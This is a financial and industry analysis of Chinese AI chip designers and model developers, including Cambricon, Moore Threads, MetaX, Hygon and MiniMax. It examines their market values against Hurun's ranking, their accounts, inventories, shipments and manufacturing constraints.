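MiniMax is a more striking example, because a valuation date one day earlier would probably have kept it out of the top ten. RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) confirms that its shares began trading on 9 January. They were offered at HK$165 and closed at HK$345. The closing price valued the company at HK$106.7 billion (Wang, 2026, *MiniMax sees market value cross HK$100b after shares jump 100% on debut*), or about 95 billion yuan, comfortably in the top ten. At the offer price,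 it would have been worth about 46 billion yuan, well short of the 73 billion needed.

MiniMax's share price also came from trading in a small part of the company. MiniMax sold about 29.2 million shares (Zhang, 2026, *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*), or roughly 9% of the total. Some of those went to cornerstone investors, institutions that agree to buy before an offering and promise to hold the shares for a time, so even fewer were available to trade.

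The listing documents of Moore Threads and MetaX both name Hygon, a processor designer missing from Hurun's ranking, as a listed company with a similar business. Both also give its market capitalisation, which MetaX (沐曦股份) put at 494 billion yuan on 2 December 2025. Hygon would have had to lose more than a third of its value in five weeks to fall below Moore Threads on 9 January. If Hurun had counted Hygon as an AI company, it would almost certainly have come second, and MetaX would have been fourth. Its rivals' choice of Hygon as a comparable company also counts against Hurun's decision to leave it out.

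### Cambricon and Hygon in 2026

Cambricon's shares kept rising in the first half of 2026. 每日经济新闻 put its market capitalisation at close to 900 billion yuan in late May, and Cambricon and Hygon shares reached their highs for the year around July. By 27 October, both had fallen more than 40% from those highs (Ge 2026, *Chart of the Day*). Cambricon was worth 574.1 billion yuan that day and Hygon 434.7 billion, which implies peak valuations above 950 billion and 720 billion yuan respectively.

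Cambricon had just announced the highest quarterly revenue and profit in its history as a listed company, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026), so business results do not explain the fall. Ge attributes the sell-off to doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure will pay off. Shares in Chinese makers of memory and of the optical parts that link servers fell on the same day, which fits that explanation better than one based on bad news about chip designers alone.

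Hygon's chairman proposed on 16 October that the company buy back 500 million to 800 million yuan of its own shares. The proposed buyback amounted to less than 0.2% of Hygon's market capitalisation, too little for the extra demand to have much direct effect on the price, though a buyback can also signal that a company's managers think its shares are cheap.

Cambricon recovered part of the loss in November. On the afternoon of the 27th, its shares were up 16% at 1,093.91 yuan, which valued the company at 687.3 billion yuan, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪股价重回1000元以上*. That is 20% more than a month earlier and 9% above Hurun's figure. Between Hurun's date and the November recovery, the shares rose by at least half and then fell by at least 40%.

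On 2 December 2025, one Cambricon share cost 1,328.73 yuan and the company was worth 560 billion yuan. By late November 2026, the share price had fallen 18% but the company's value had risen 23%. Share prices alone don't show this rise because the number of shares also changed, growing from about 422 million to 628 million as implied by these figures. Selling that many new shares at market prices would have raised about 200 billion yuan, so Cambricon almost certainly gave existing shareholders extra shares at no charge. Such a bonus issue lowers the price of each share without changing the company's value.

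Because of the extra shares, comparing old price targets directly with Cambricon's share prices in autumn 2026 makes the targets look more optimistic than they were. In 2025 Goldman Sachs set a 12-month target of 2,104 yuan for Cambricon, which then traded at 1,355, according to City News Service's *AI Bubble?*. Adjusted for the extra shares, that target corresponds to a company value of about 890 billion yuan. Cambricon passed that value by July 2026 but was well below it in October.

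### The end of the lock-ups

Moore Threads' shares were still more than 420% above the offer price in early August, when the company announced plans for a second listing in Hong Kong (Dina, 2026, *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%*). At that price, the company was worth about 280 billion yuan, almost exactly its value at the close of its first day of trading eight months earlier.

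The lock-ups then began to end, which gave a rough test of whether scarcity had been holding the price up. On 7 September, investors who had bought 25.8 million shares in the offering became free to sell them. This increased the number of tradable shares by 85%, according to *摩尔线程绕不开“解禁潮”* (苏, 2026), an article from Tencent's technology news service. The price fell 20%, the STAR Market's daily limit, to 415.49 yuan. The company's market capitalisation dropped to 195.3 billion yuan, falling below 200 billion for the first time, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* (2026).

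The sellers had paid 114.28 yuan a share and could still more than triple their money at the lower price. One chip industry veteran told 苏 that it would be strange for them not to sell, whatever the company's results. The lock-up dates had been public since December 2025, and if investors had fully allowed for the new supply in advance, the price would have adjusted earlier. Its fall on the day itself is therefore fairly good evidence that the shortage of shares had affected the price.

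Evidence from other companies is mixed. MiniMax also fell sharply when its first lock-ups ended in July, but Zhipu's shares rose 13% on the day that 5.76% of them became tradable. 苏 reports two common explanations for Zhipu's rise: its cornerstone investors had promised to keep their shares, and the tradable portion was still small even afterwards. Unlocking shares seems to lower the price only when their holders want to sell.

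On 7 December 2026, 47 Moore Threads shareholders will become free to sell a much larger block, 185.9 million shares, according to 东方财富网's *摩尔线程：1.86亿股限售股将于12月7日上市流通* (2026). These make up 39.55% of the company, and most belong to people and funds that invested before the listing. The tradable portion will rise from about 12% to 51%. At September's price, the newly tradable shares would be worth 77 billion yuan, more than the whole company was worth at its offer price.

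Several of the shareholders have said they will keep their shares. 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程近四成股份明日解禁，多家国资及产业资本股东表态继续持有* (2026) reports that a fund linked to China Mobile has no plans to sell for now, and that others, including two state-backed investors, promise that any sales will be orderly. These are statements of intent and do not create new lock-ups. On 24 November the company also announced a buyback of 500 million to 1 billion yuan, at no more than 511 yuan a share, according to 财新网's *摩尔线程近四成股本迎解禁 多家国资股东表态继续持有* (2026). Even the full amount would buy only a little over 1% of the shares that become tradable in December.

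Trading in a small number of shares will probably set MetaX's price for longer than it does Moore Threads'. Most of MetaX's big outside investors must keep nearly all their shares for three years from the day they acquired them. The venture capital firm HongShan, formerly Sequoia China, can sell all 19.2 million of its Moore Threads shares after one year, but only about 0.5 million of the 12.5 million shares in its largest MetaX holding. MetaX's market price is therefore a weaker guide to what its other owners think the company is worth.

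### Are the shares overpriced?

On 3 December 2026, the American investment research firm Morningstar published its first ratings of Chinese AI chip designers and called their shares "grossly overvalued". It rated them "no-moat", meaning that it sees no lasting advantage to protect their profits from competitors.

Morningstar's *688256*, a page titled with Cambricon's stock code, gives more optimistic forecasts for the company than that verdict suggests. Its analysts Phelix Lee and Carlyn Tan expect revenue to grow by an average of 89% a year to 2028, which would multiply it by almost seven over three years. They also expect Cambricon's share of the Chinese market to rise from an estimated 7% in 2025 to a peak of 17% by 2027.

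Lee and Tan have doubts about later years, when they think Huawei and the large internet companies that design chips for their own use will take business from Cambricon. They forecast that its chip sales volume will grow only 8% a year from 2030 to 2035, while the market grows at a mid-teens rate. If the market grows 15% a year, Cambricon would lose more than a quarter of its market share in those five years. A fast-growing company's share price depends heavily on profits many years ahead, so an investor can accept Morningstar's forecast for 2028 and still find the shares too expensive.

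A private investor whom 苏 interviewed in September thinks that Chinese AI chips cost too much for what they do, and that rising memory prices will make this worse in 2027. He expects the big technology companies and AI laboratories to balk at the price, but he thinks orders from computing centres around the country could make up part of the loss.

Shares in companies that supply the AI chip industry rose quickly around 1 December, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Three of these companies, which make packaging materials, packaged chips and chipmaking equipment, rose by the 20% daily limit on 30 November. Zhao Xi, investment director at the Shanghai firm Yinghao Asset Management, attributed the rally to tighter US export restrictions, which strengthen the case for buying Chinese chips, and to hopes that Huawei will greatly increase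 production. Zhao cited market expectations that Huawei could raise its monthly capacity for the newest Ascend chips from tens of thousands to more than 100,000, perhaps to several times that number.

The Chinese brokerage Orient Securities added that leading model developers plan to adopt domestic chips faster and now want them rather than just tolerate them. Cambricon's management has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue for 2026 to 2028.

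Both sides expect Chinese AI chip sales to grow very fast for several years. But Orient Securities expects model developers to adopt chips from Huawei and Alibaba. Huawei has no listed shares, so investors who want to profit from its growth have to buy shares in its suppliers. The rally in those shares reflects a bet on Chinese AI chips in general. It gives little support for valuing Cambricon at 687 billion yuan, and it partly supports Morningstar's view that Huawei will be hard to compete with.

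Morningstar's reasoning about competition is therefore fairly persuasive, but its verdict on the price is less certain because it relies on forecasts as far ahead as 2035. It also gives little indication of when the price might fall. Sinolink's target of 182 yuan implied that Moore Threads was far too expensive on its first day of trading, yet nine months later, after the worst fall in their history, the shares still cost more than twice that target.

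### The ranking at later prices

Hurun has not published a newer AI ranking. The Hurun Research Institute's English release page lists none up to October 2026, though it never listed the January one either. Both editions so far came out in January, so the next is likely in January 2027. The values below give an early, partial idea of how the order may change. They come from different dates during a volatile autumn, so small gaps between them mean little.

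| Company | Around the January 2026 list (billion yuan) | Later value (billion yuan) | Date of later value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambricon | 630 | 687 | 27 November 2026 |
| Hygon (not ranked) | 494 | 435 | 27 October 2026 |
| DeepSeek (not ranked) | no public value | 340 | June 2026, Hurun's estimate |
| Moore Threads | 310 | 195 | 7 September 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | at most 73 | 136 | June 2026, Hurun's estimate |

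A chip firm almost certainly still leads. To overtake Cambricon at its late-November value, MetaX would need to be worth 2.7 times its January value, and iFlytek more than five times. Zhipu was outside the top ten in January, so it was worth at most about 73 billion yuan and would need to be worth more than nine times that. If Hurun counted Hygon, chip firms would probably hold the first two places.

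Second and third place are less secure. After losing 37% of its value, Moore Threads was worth 195 billion yuan, which would have put it third on the January list, behind MetaX and well ahead of iFlytek at 130 billion. But a model developer could have passed it since. To do so, MiniMax would need to be worth a little more than twice its first-day value, and Zhipu at least 2.7 times its January value. DeepSeek would already be ahead of Moore Threads if Hurun admitted it to the list.

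The count of seven chip firms in the top ten is the part of the headline most likely to change. Rockchip, Biren and VeriSilicon were near the bottom of the top ten in January, where a moderate fall in share price or one fast-growing newcomer is enough to push a company out. At Hurun's June valuation, one such newcomer, Moonshot AI, would have pushed out the tenth company, most likely VeriSilicon, and reduced the count to six.

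CXMT, the largest new chip listing of 2026, would probably not appear in Hurun's ranking under its present rules. The company is China's leading maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. It sold shares in Shanghai in July at a price that valued it at 579 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026). On 23 October, 第一财经 reported that CXMT had again become the most valuable company on the mainland exchanges, which puts it above Cambricon. Demand from AI has driven up memory prices, but CXMT's memory goes into all kinds of computers, so Hurun would probably not regard AI as its core business.

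## Revenue and profit in the company accounts

Cambricon leads the ranked chip firms in sales and profit as well as in market value. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 9.5 billion yuan, nearly three times that of Moore Threads. It is the only one of Hurun's four data-centre chip designers to earn a large profit from selling chips. Moore Threads and MetaX are growing fast, but in January 2026 investors were paying much more per yuan of sales for them than for Cambricon.

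A share price reflects what investors expect, while a company's accounts record what it has already sold and spent. An outside auditor checks the accounts once a year. Even accurate accounts can be a poor guide to the future, for instance when one huge order inflates a year's revenue or profit comes from investments instead of products. The figures for 2026 are also less certain than those for full years. Cambricon's third-quarter report, for example, gives unaudited figures.

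### Growth since 2024

The table compares the first nine months of 2025 and 2026, in billions of yuan. Biren's figures cover only the first half of each year. Some 2025 figures are derived from the growth rates the companies reported.

| Company | Revenue 2025 | Revenue 2026 | Profit 2025 | Profit 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambricon | 4.61 | 9.53 | 1.60 | 3.71 |
| Moore Threads | 0.78 | 3.29 | −0.72 | 0.04 |
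| MetaX | 1.24 | 2.82 | −0.35 | 0.64 |
| Biren (half-year) | 0.06 | 1.24 | −1.60 | −0.38 |
| Hygon (not ranked) | 9.49 | 14.96 | 1.96 | 2.85 |

The figures for Hygon, and MetaX's loss in 2025, come from 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). Those for Biren come from 凤凰网科技's *壁仞科技发布2026年上半年财报* (2026).

Cambricon's fastest growth came in 2025. Its revenue rose from about 1.2 billion yuan in 2024 to 6.5 billion, and it made a profit of 2.06 billion after losing about 450 million the year before, based on the totals and growth rates in 中财网's *寒武纪全栈AI芯片放量* (2026).

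Moore Threads had revenue of roughly 440 million yuan in 2024, judging by the price-to-sales ratio in its listing document. Its revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was 4.01 billion yuan, according to 财经网's *摩尔线程发布2026年三季报* (2026). Subtracting the first nine months of 2026 leaves about 720 million yuan for the last quarter of 2025, which brings the 2025 total to about 1.51 billion.

Nearly half of Moore Threads' 2025 revenue came in the last three months. In the quarter before that, it had sold only 83 million yuan of products, after about 700 million in the first half. With sales this uneven, growth rates for single quarters mean little. 卜 (2026) reports in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up 1,774% on a year earlier. The increase is that large mostly because the comparison is with the 83 million. The nine-month increase of 319% is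 a better guide to the company's growth.

Biren's revenue growth in the first half of 2026, to 21 times the level a year earlier, has a similar explanation. The company said it had delivered most of its high-end products in the second half of 2025, according to *壁仞科技：上半年营收暴涨2107%* (杨, 2026). Its revenue grew 207% in 2025 as a whole, Chi reports.

### Profit from chips and profit from other sources

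Listed companies in mainland China also report a second profit figure, which leaves out one-off items such as investment gains and some government subsidies. Cambricon's profit was 3.71 billion yuan with these items and 3.52 billion without them. It does not depend on one-off subsidies, which came to 123 million yuan, about 3% of the larger figure. Cambricon's total subsidies may be higher, because Chinese rules let a company treat regular subsidies tied to its ordinary business as recurring income.

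MetaX's headline profit is a poor guide to its chip business. One-off items made up 59% of its 639 million yuan nine-month profit, according to 凤凰网's *财报揭秘室｜沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026). In the first half, MetaX gained 926 million yuan on financial assets, while its underlying business lost 49 million. In the third quarter, the underlying business made 308 million, but the financial assets lost 383 million and total profit fell to 27 million.

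MetaX attributed its return to profit partly to much larger investments in other companies in its supply chain. If those companies also depend on demand for Chinese chips, a fall in that demand could reduce MetaX's sales and its investment gains at the same time.

Moore Threads made a profit of 38 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but without one-off items it lost 131 million. Its prospectus gave 2027 as the earliest year for a first annual profit, so it is still ahead of schedule. In the third quarter, it made a profit of 20 million yuan without one-off items. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, fell from 62% to 54% in a year. 卜 suggests changes in products, supply costs, customers or pricing as possible causes, but the accounts are not detailed enough to tell which.

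Biren's net loss shrank by 76%, from 1.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to 377 million a year later. Most of that improvement came from its stock-market listing. Before the listing, Biren's investors had the right to sell their shares back to the company, which Biren had to record as a debt. Any increase in that debt counted as a cost, although no money changed hands. The right ended when Biren listed in January 2026. The company's adjusted loss, a better measure of the business, fell by 39%, from 552 million to 337 million.

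Research spending explains much of the remaining difference in profit. In the nine months, Moore Threads spent 1.34 billion yuan on research, or 41% of its revenue, while Cambricon spent 1.23 billion, or 13%. Biren spent 65% of its revenue on research in the first half, based on figures in Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026). The smaller companies could become solidly profitable fairly quickly if their sales keep growing faster than their research budgets.

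### Cambricon's few customers

*Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Cambricon's five largest customers provided 94% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, and that one of them provided about 80%, or roughly 2.3 billion yuan. Chinese media identify the largest customer as ByteDance. Cambricon has not disclosed whether it has become less dependent on this customer since then. If the customer still provided 80% of revenue and halved its orders, Cambricon would lose 40% of its revenue.

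Cambricon has lost a dominant customer before: Huawei, which licensed its processor designs in 2017. Licensing at one point brought in more than 90% of Cambricon's revenue, according to *寒武纪：上半年暴赚23亿，下半年看交付* (金, 2026). After the partnership ended, Cambricon relied until 2023 on computing clusters for governments and state-owned companies. Orders from large internet companies began to grow rapidly in 2024. Data-centre chips now account for more than 99.9% of its revenue, so it has no other product line that could make up for a fall in chip sales.

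The customer base shows some signs of widening. 卜 reports that financial companies as well as internet companies drove the growth in the first half of 2026, and Caixin Global (2026) names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the buyers. Neither gives amounts, so the dependence on one buyer may have eased only slightly.

Moore Threads may soon gain a large customer. It has announced plans with JD Cloud, part of the online retailer JD.com, for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). The project would probably increase the company's revenue greatly, but could also make it dependent on one buyer, as Cambricon is.

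### Stockpiles and cash

Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon reported a combined profit of 7.2 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, but their operations together used 6.8 billion yuan in cash. Cambricon's operating cash flow (money received from customers minus payments to suppliers, staff and the tax office) was 228 million yuan. MetaX's was −1.3 billion, Hygon's −2.4 billion and Moore Threads' −3.3 billion.

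The main reason is that the companies are buying chips and parts much faster than they sell them. A purchase uses cash immediately but reduces profit only when the company sells the finished product or writes down its value. Cambricon's inventory reached 11.7 billion yuan at the end of September, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It had grown 41% since June, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). Hygon's inventory had risen 39% since the start of the year, to 8.9 billion yuan, and Moore Threads held 3.4 billion yuan.

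Comparing these stockpiles with revenue understates their size, because companies record inventory at cost while revenue includes the seller's margin. Cambricon's gross margin was 56% in the second quarter, according to 中财网's *寒武纪存货82亿大增 AI算力H2业绩确定性高* (2026). At that margin, the products it sold in the third quarter cost it about 1.55 billion yuan, so its inventory would last nearly two years at the same rate of sales. Moore Threads' inventory would last a little over a year.

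Two explanations are plausible. The companies may be securing scarce supplies for a big increase in sales, or demand may be weaker than they expected. Their advance payments to suppliers support the first. By the end of September, Cambricon had paid 3.0 billion yuan for goods it had not yet received, and Moore Threads 2.6 billion, 郑 reports. MetaX had paid 2.3 billion. A company with unsold chips and weak demand would have little reason to pay early for more. Moore Threads attributes its spending to larger production and "strategic" stockpiling.

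Customers have paid the chip firms little in advance. Ge reports that Cambricon held only 141 million yuan in advance payments for undelivered products, and that Hygon's balance of such payments fell from 2 billion yuan to 12 million in nine months. The firms therefore bear most of the risk if orders fall short or newer chips make their stock obsolete. Write-downs are still small. MetaX recorded 69 million yuan in losses on inventory and related contract costs in those nine months.

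Supplier credit also makes Cambricon's cash flow look healthier. Its notes payable (written promises to pay by a fixed date) increased from 351 million yuan at the end of 2025 to nearly 5 billion. If Cambricon had paid those bills in cash, its operating cash flow would have been about −4.4 billion yuan. It had only 555 million yuan in cash and bank deposits at the end of September. It also had about 6 billion yuan in other assets, excluding inventory, advance payments and customers' unpaid bills, and some of these may be investments it can sell quickly.

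Moore Threads had 5.4 billion yuan in cash, down 41% since the end of 2025. At the rate its operations used cash in 2026, this cash would last about 15 months, so it has good reason to want a second listing in Hong Kong.

MetaX collected 2.67 billion yuan from customers in the nine months. It paid 2.59 billion for goods and services and another 840 million to its staff. Part of the shortfall arose because customers' unpaid bills nearly doubled to 1.4 billion yuan, about half of its nine-month revenue.

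### Price-to-sales ratios

The next table divides each company's value around the date of Hurun's ranking by its revenue for 2025.

| Company | Value (billion yuan) | 2025 revenue (billion yuan) | Price-to-sales ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore Threads | 310 | 1.51 | 206 |
| MiniMax | 95 | about 0.5 | about 190 |
| MetaX | 250 | about 1.65 | about 150 |
| Cambricon | 630 | 6.50 | 97 |
| Hygon | 494 | about 12.7 | about 39 |
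| Nvidia | about 30,000 | about 1,300 | about 23 |
| VeriSilicon | about 73 | 3.15 | about 23 |

(The revenue figures for MetaX, Hygon and MiniMax assume that the last quarter of 2025 matched the average of the first three. MetaX's ratio cannot be above 202, even if it sold nothing in that quarter. MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months was about $53 million. Nvidia's is for the four quarters to October 2025, about $187 billion. Hygon's value is from 2 December 2025.)

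MiniMax, a model developer, had a ratio close to that of Moore Threads, so the highest ratios were not limited to chip firms. Both companies had listed only recently, and few of their shares were available to trade. Among the chip firms, those with the least revenue tended to have the highest ratios, as one would expect if investors were paying mainly for future growth.

The companies achieved much of that growth. If revenue continues at its average pace from the first nine months of 2026, Moore Threads' January value will be 71 times its revenue for the year, MetaX's 66 times and Cambricon's 50 times. Biren's will be 30 to 40 times if its revenue continues at its first-half pace. These ratios are all still well above Nvidia's in January.

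Cambricon would need annual revenue of about 27 billion yuan, 4.2 times its 2025 total, to reach a ratio of 23 while still worth 630 billion yuan. An investor who bought in January would by then have made nothing on the share price. The company's target of at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over 2026 to 2028 implies that it will easily reach that level. A broker's forecast reported by 中财网, of 16.6, 31.5 and 52 billion yuan for those years, adds up to almost exactly 100 billion. The broker may have just spread the company's target over the period, so the forecast provides little independent support for it.

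The target looks ambitious given recent sales. To reach 16.6 billion yuan in 2026, Cambricon would have to sell 7.1 billion in the last quarter, twice as much as in the third. If fourth-quarter revenue instead grows 13.5% over the previous quarter, as it did in the third, the 2026 total will be about 13.5 billion yuan, and revenue would have to grow about 108% in both 2027 and 2028 to meet the target. Quarterly growth of 13.5% amounts to only 66% a year, but either that rate or the 89% a year that Morningstar forecasts would take Cambricon's revenue past 27 billion yuan in 2028. A ratio like Nvidia's is therefore a realistic prospect within about three years of the ranking.

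To justify its January value at the same ratio, Moore Threads would need revenue of about 13.5 billion yuan, nine times its 2025 total. MetaX would need about 11 billion. In October 2026, MetaX made some of its employees' shares conditional on revenue of 6 billion yuan in 2027 and 30 billion over 2027 to 2029. Meeting both targets exactly would require averaging 12 billion a year in 2028 and 2029, so by its own plans MetaX would need two or three more years to reach 11 billion. By the end of October, the company was worth only about 180 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026). At that value, it would need revenue of about 8 billion.

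### The order by revenue and by profit

In the first half of 2026, the four data-centre chip designers ranked in the same order by revenue as on Hurun's list: Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren. When Hurun made the list, MetaX was still ahead of Moore Threads in the accounts, having sold over 50% more in the first nine months of 2025. MetaX almost certainly stayed ahead for the full year, since it needed only about 270 million yuan of sales in the last quarter, less than in any of the previous three. Investors who valued Moore Threads more highly in January were right that it would overtake MetaX in sales.

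MetaX made a higher profit than Moore Threads in the first nine months of 2026, with or without one-off items. Cambricon came first on both measures, and Biren was still making a loss in its latest accounts.

The accounts match the order of the ranking better than they match the gaps in value between the companies. Moore Threads was worth half as much as Cambricon in January, but it had less than a quarter of Cambricon's 2025 revenue and was making a loss. Hygon, which Hurun left out, had revenue of 9.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than any of the four ranked companies, including Cambricon with 6 billion. Part of Hygon's revenue came from general-purpose processors, so it does not necessarily sell more AI chips than Cambricon.

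Across the rest of the top ten, value is only weakly related to revenue. VeriSilicon, probably tenth, had twice the 2025 revenue of Moore Threads but less than a quarter of its value. iFlytek, the speech recognition company in fourth place, had revenue of more than 20 billion yuan in 2024, over three times Cambricon's 2025 revenue. A ranking by revenue would put iFlytek ahead of every chip firm on Hurun's list.

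## Chips sold, chips that can be made and how well they perform

Huawei, which Hurun's ranking excludes as too diversified, sells more data-centre AI chips than Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren combined. All five companies compete for the same scarce factory capacity and memory, and Huawei probably gets the largest share. Nvidia's best chips are still several times as fast as Huawei's.

### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

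The market research firm IDC has the most detailed estimates of who sells AI chips in China. It counts server accelerators, including cards and other modules. The 2025 figures come from a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Those for the first half of 2026 come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) and from 东方财富网.

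| Supplier | Units, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Units, first half of 2026 | Share, first half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 90,000–100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
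| Moore Threads | no figure | no figure | 50,000–70,000 | about 3% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 2% | at most 70,000 | at most 3% |
| All Chinese suppliers | 1.65 million | 41% | at most 1.33 million | at most 66% |

(The approximate figures and ranges follow from IDC's percentages and rounded totals. The limit for MetaX assumes that IDC still tracks the company, which is not among the six largest Chinese suppliers in 2026.)

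Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export restrictions, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million accelerators to China in the first half of 2025, 1 million in the second half and 678,000 in the first half of 2026.

Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to about 500,000 and then 572,000 over the same three half-years. The slower growth in 2026 was probably due to a shortage of chips rather than of buyers. Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

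The largest Chinese sellers are not the companies at the top of Hurun's list. Huawei and T-Head together shipped 65% of the Chinese-designed accelerators sold in 2025, and neither is in Hurun's top ten. Cambricon, first on the list, tied for third place among Chinese suppliers with Kunlunxin, which is not in the top ten either. The four ranked data-centre chip designers together had between 11% and 20% of Chinese suppliers' shipments, or 5% to 8% of the whole market. (The range is wide because IDC's published figures do not cover Moore Threads or Biren for that year.)

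Cambricon is gaining, however. It shipped nearly as many chips in the first six months of 2026 as in all of 2025, and moved ahead of Kunlunxin. ByteDance has reportedly pre-ordered 200,000 Cambricon chips, according to TrendForce's *China’s AI Chip Makers Make Waves*. That is more than Cambricon sold in 2025.

Morningstar also ranks Cambricon third among Chinese designers by volume, behind Huawei and T-Head, but gives it a 7% share in 2025, more than twice IDC's figure. The two figures probably differ only because Morningstar's leaves out Nvidia and AMD. Cambricon's 116,000 units were 3% of all accelerators sold in China and 7% of those from Chinese suppliers.

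If so, Morningstar's forecast of 17% by 2027 is more ambitious than it looks. By the same measure, Cambricon's share was still only 7% to 8% in the first half of 2026, because its Chinese rivals were growing quickly too. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to ship 4.8 million AI chips in 2027, 东方财富网 reports. A 17% share of that would be about 816,000 chips, seven times what Cambricon shipped in 2025 and slightly more than Huawei shipped that year.

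### Why other estimates differ

Forecasts of the Chinese suppliers' market share in 2026 vary widely. Morgan Stanley expects China to supply 45% of its own AI chips, up from 35% in 2025. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of the high-end market. The brokerage Bernstein expects Nvidia's share to fall from 40% to 8%, according to MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*.

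TrendForce's forecast is hard to reconcile with IDC's count. Even if Nvidia had sold nothing in China after June, it would have had 17% of the market for the year if the total market had stayed at 4 million units. TrendForce must use a narrower definition of the market, leave out some of Nvidia's chips, or expect the market to grow enormously in the second half.

Shipment figures depend heavily on what counts as "high-end". DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of the 1.65 million Chinese accelerators that IDC counted. The rest were presumably simpler or cheaper products.

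Counting units also makes Chinese suppliers look larger than counting revenue would. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2026 was roughly 60,000 to 67,000 yuan (about $9,000) for each accelerator IDC counted. Nvidia's B300 sells for about $40,000, more than four times as much. A market share based on computing power would also favour Nvidia if many of its best chips are reaching China.

US rules prevent Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, from entering China legally. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 34% share of China's data-centre AI chip market, or whether they include those two. Chips that arrive through other countries, or that a Chinese company rents in a foreign data centre, are easy to miss or count in the wrong place. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said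 in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China is hard to measure, but that Huawei's Ascend chips should already be ahead in the sales Huawei can count.

The older H200, which the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell in China, probably makes up only a small part of the 678,000 chips in IDC's count. Nvidia executives have said that H200 sales to China bring in less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue, according to 东方财富网. Even at $10,000 each, 678,000 chips would cost $6.8 billion, or about 7% of half a year's revenue at Nvidia's 2025 level. Some of the other chips may have entered China indirectly.

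IDC's unit count is still the best available guide, because it covers a period that has ended and gives separate figures for most of the main suppliers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, close to IDC's count of 812,000 shipped. Epoch AI used a different method, estimating how much memory Huawei can obtain from each source and how many chips that memory can supply.

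IDC's figure for MetaX is more doubtful. It implies about 66,000 cards in 2025, more than twice the number of C500-series chips MetaX had delivered by the time of Hurun's ranking. IDC may have included cheaper products, or MetaX's own figure may have been several months old.

### Foundries, memory and packaging

A data-centre AI chip has two main parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon, does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside it to hold data and deliver it quickly. A factory mounts both parts on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity is enough to delay production of the finished chip.

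Chinese designers depend on SMIC to make their logic dies because export restrictions cut them off from advanced foreign foundries. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. With older machines, it has to expose the same layer several times to print fine lines, which is slow and causes more errors. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

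Yield, the share of dies that work, is another problem. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, the silicon disc from which a foundry cuts the dies, so a larger die is more likely to have a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would be flawless, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies.

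The defect rate in this example is illustrative, and SMIC's may be quite different, but the die sizes are Huawei's. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while SMIC makes most or all of the 950's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working chips from SMIC. DIGITIMES also lists low yields on advanced processes among the main limits on Chinese suppliers.

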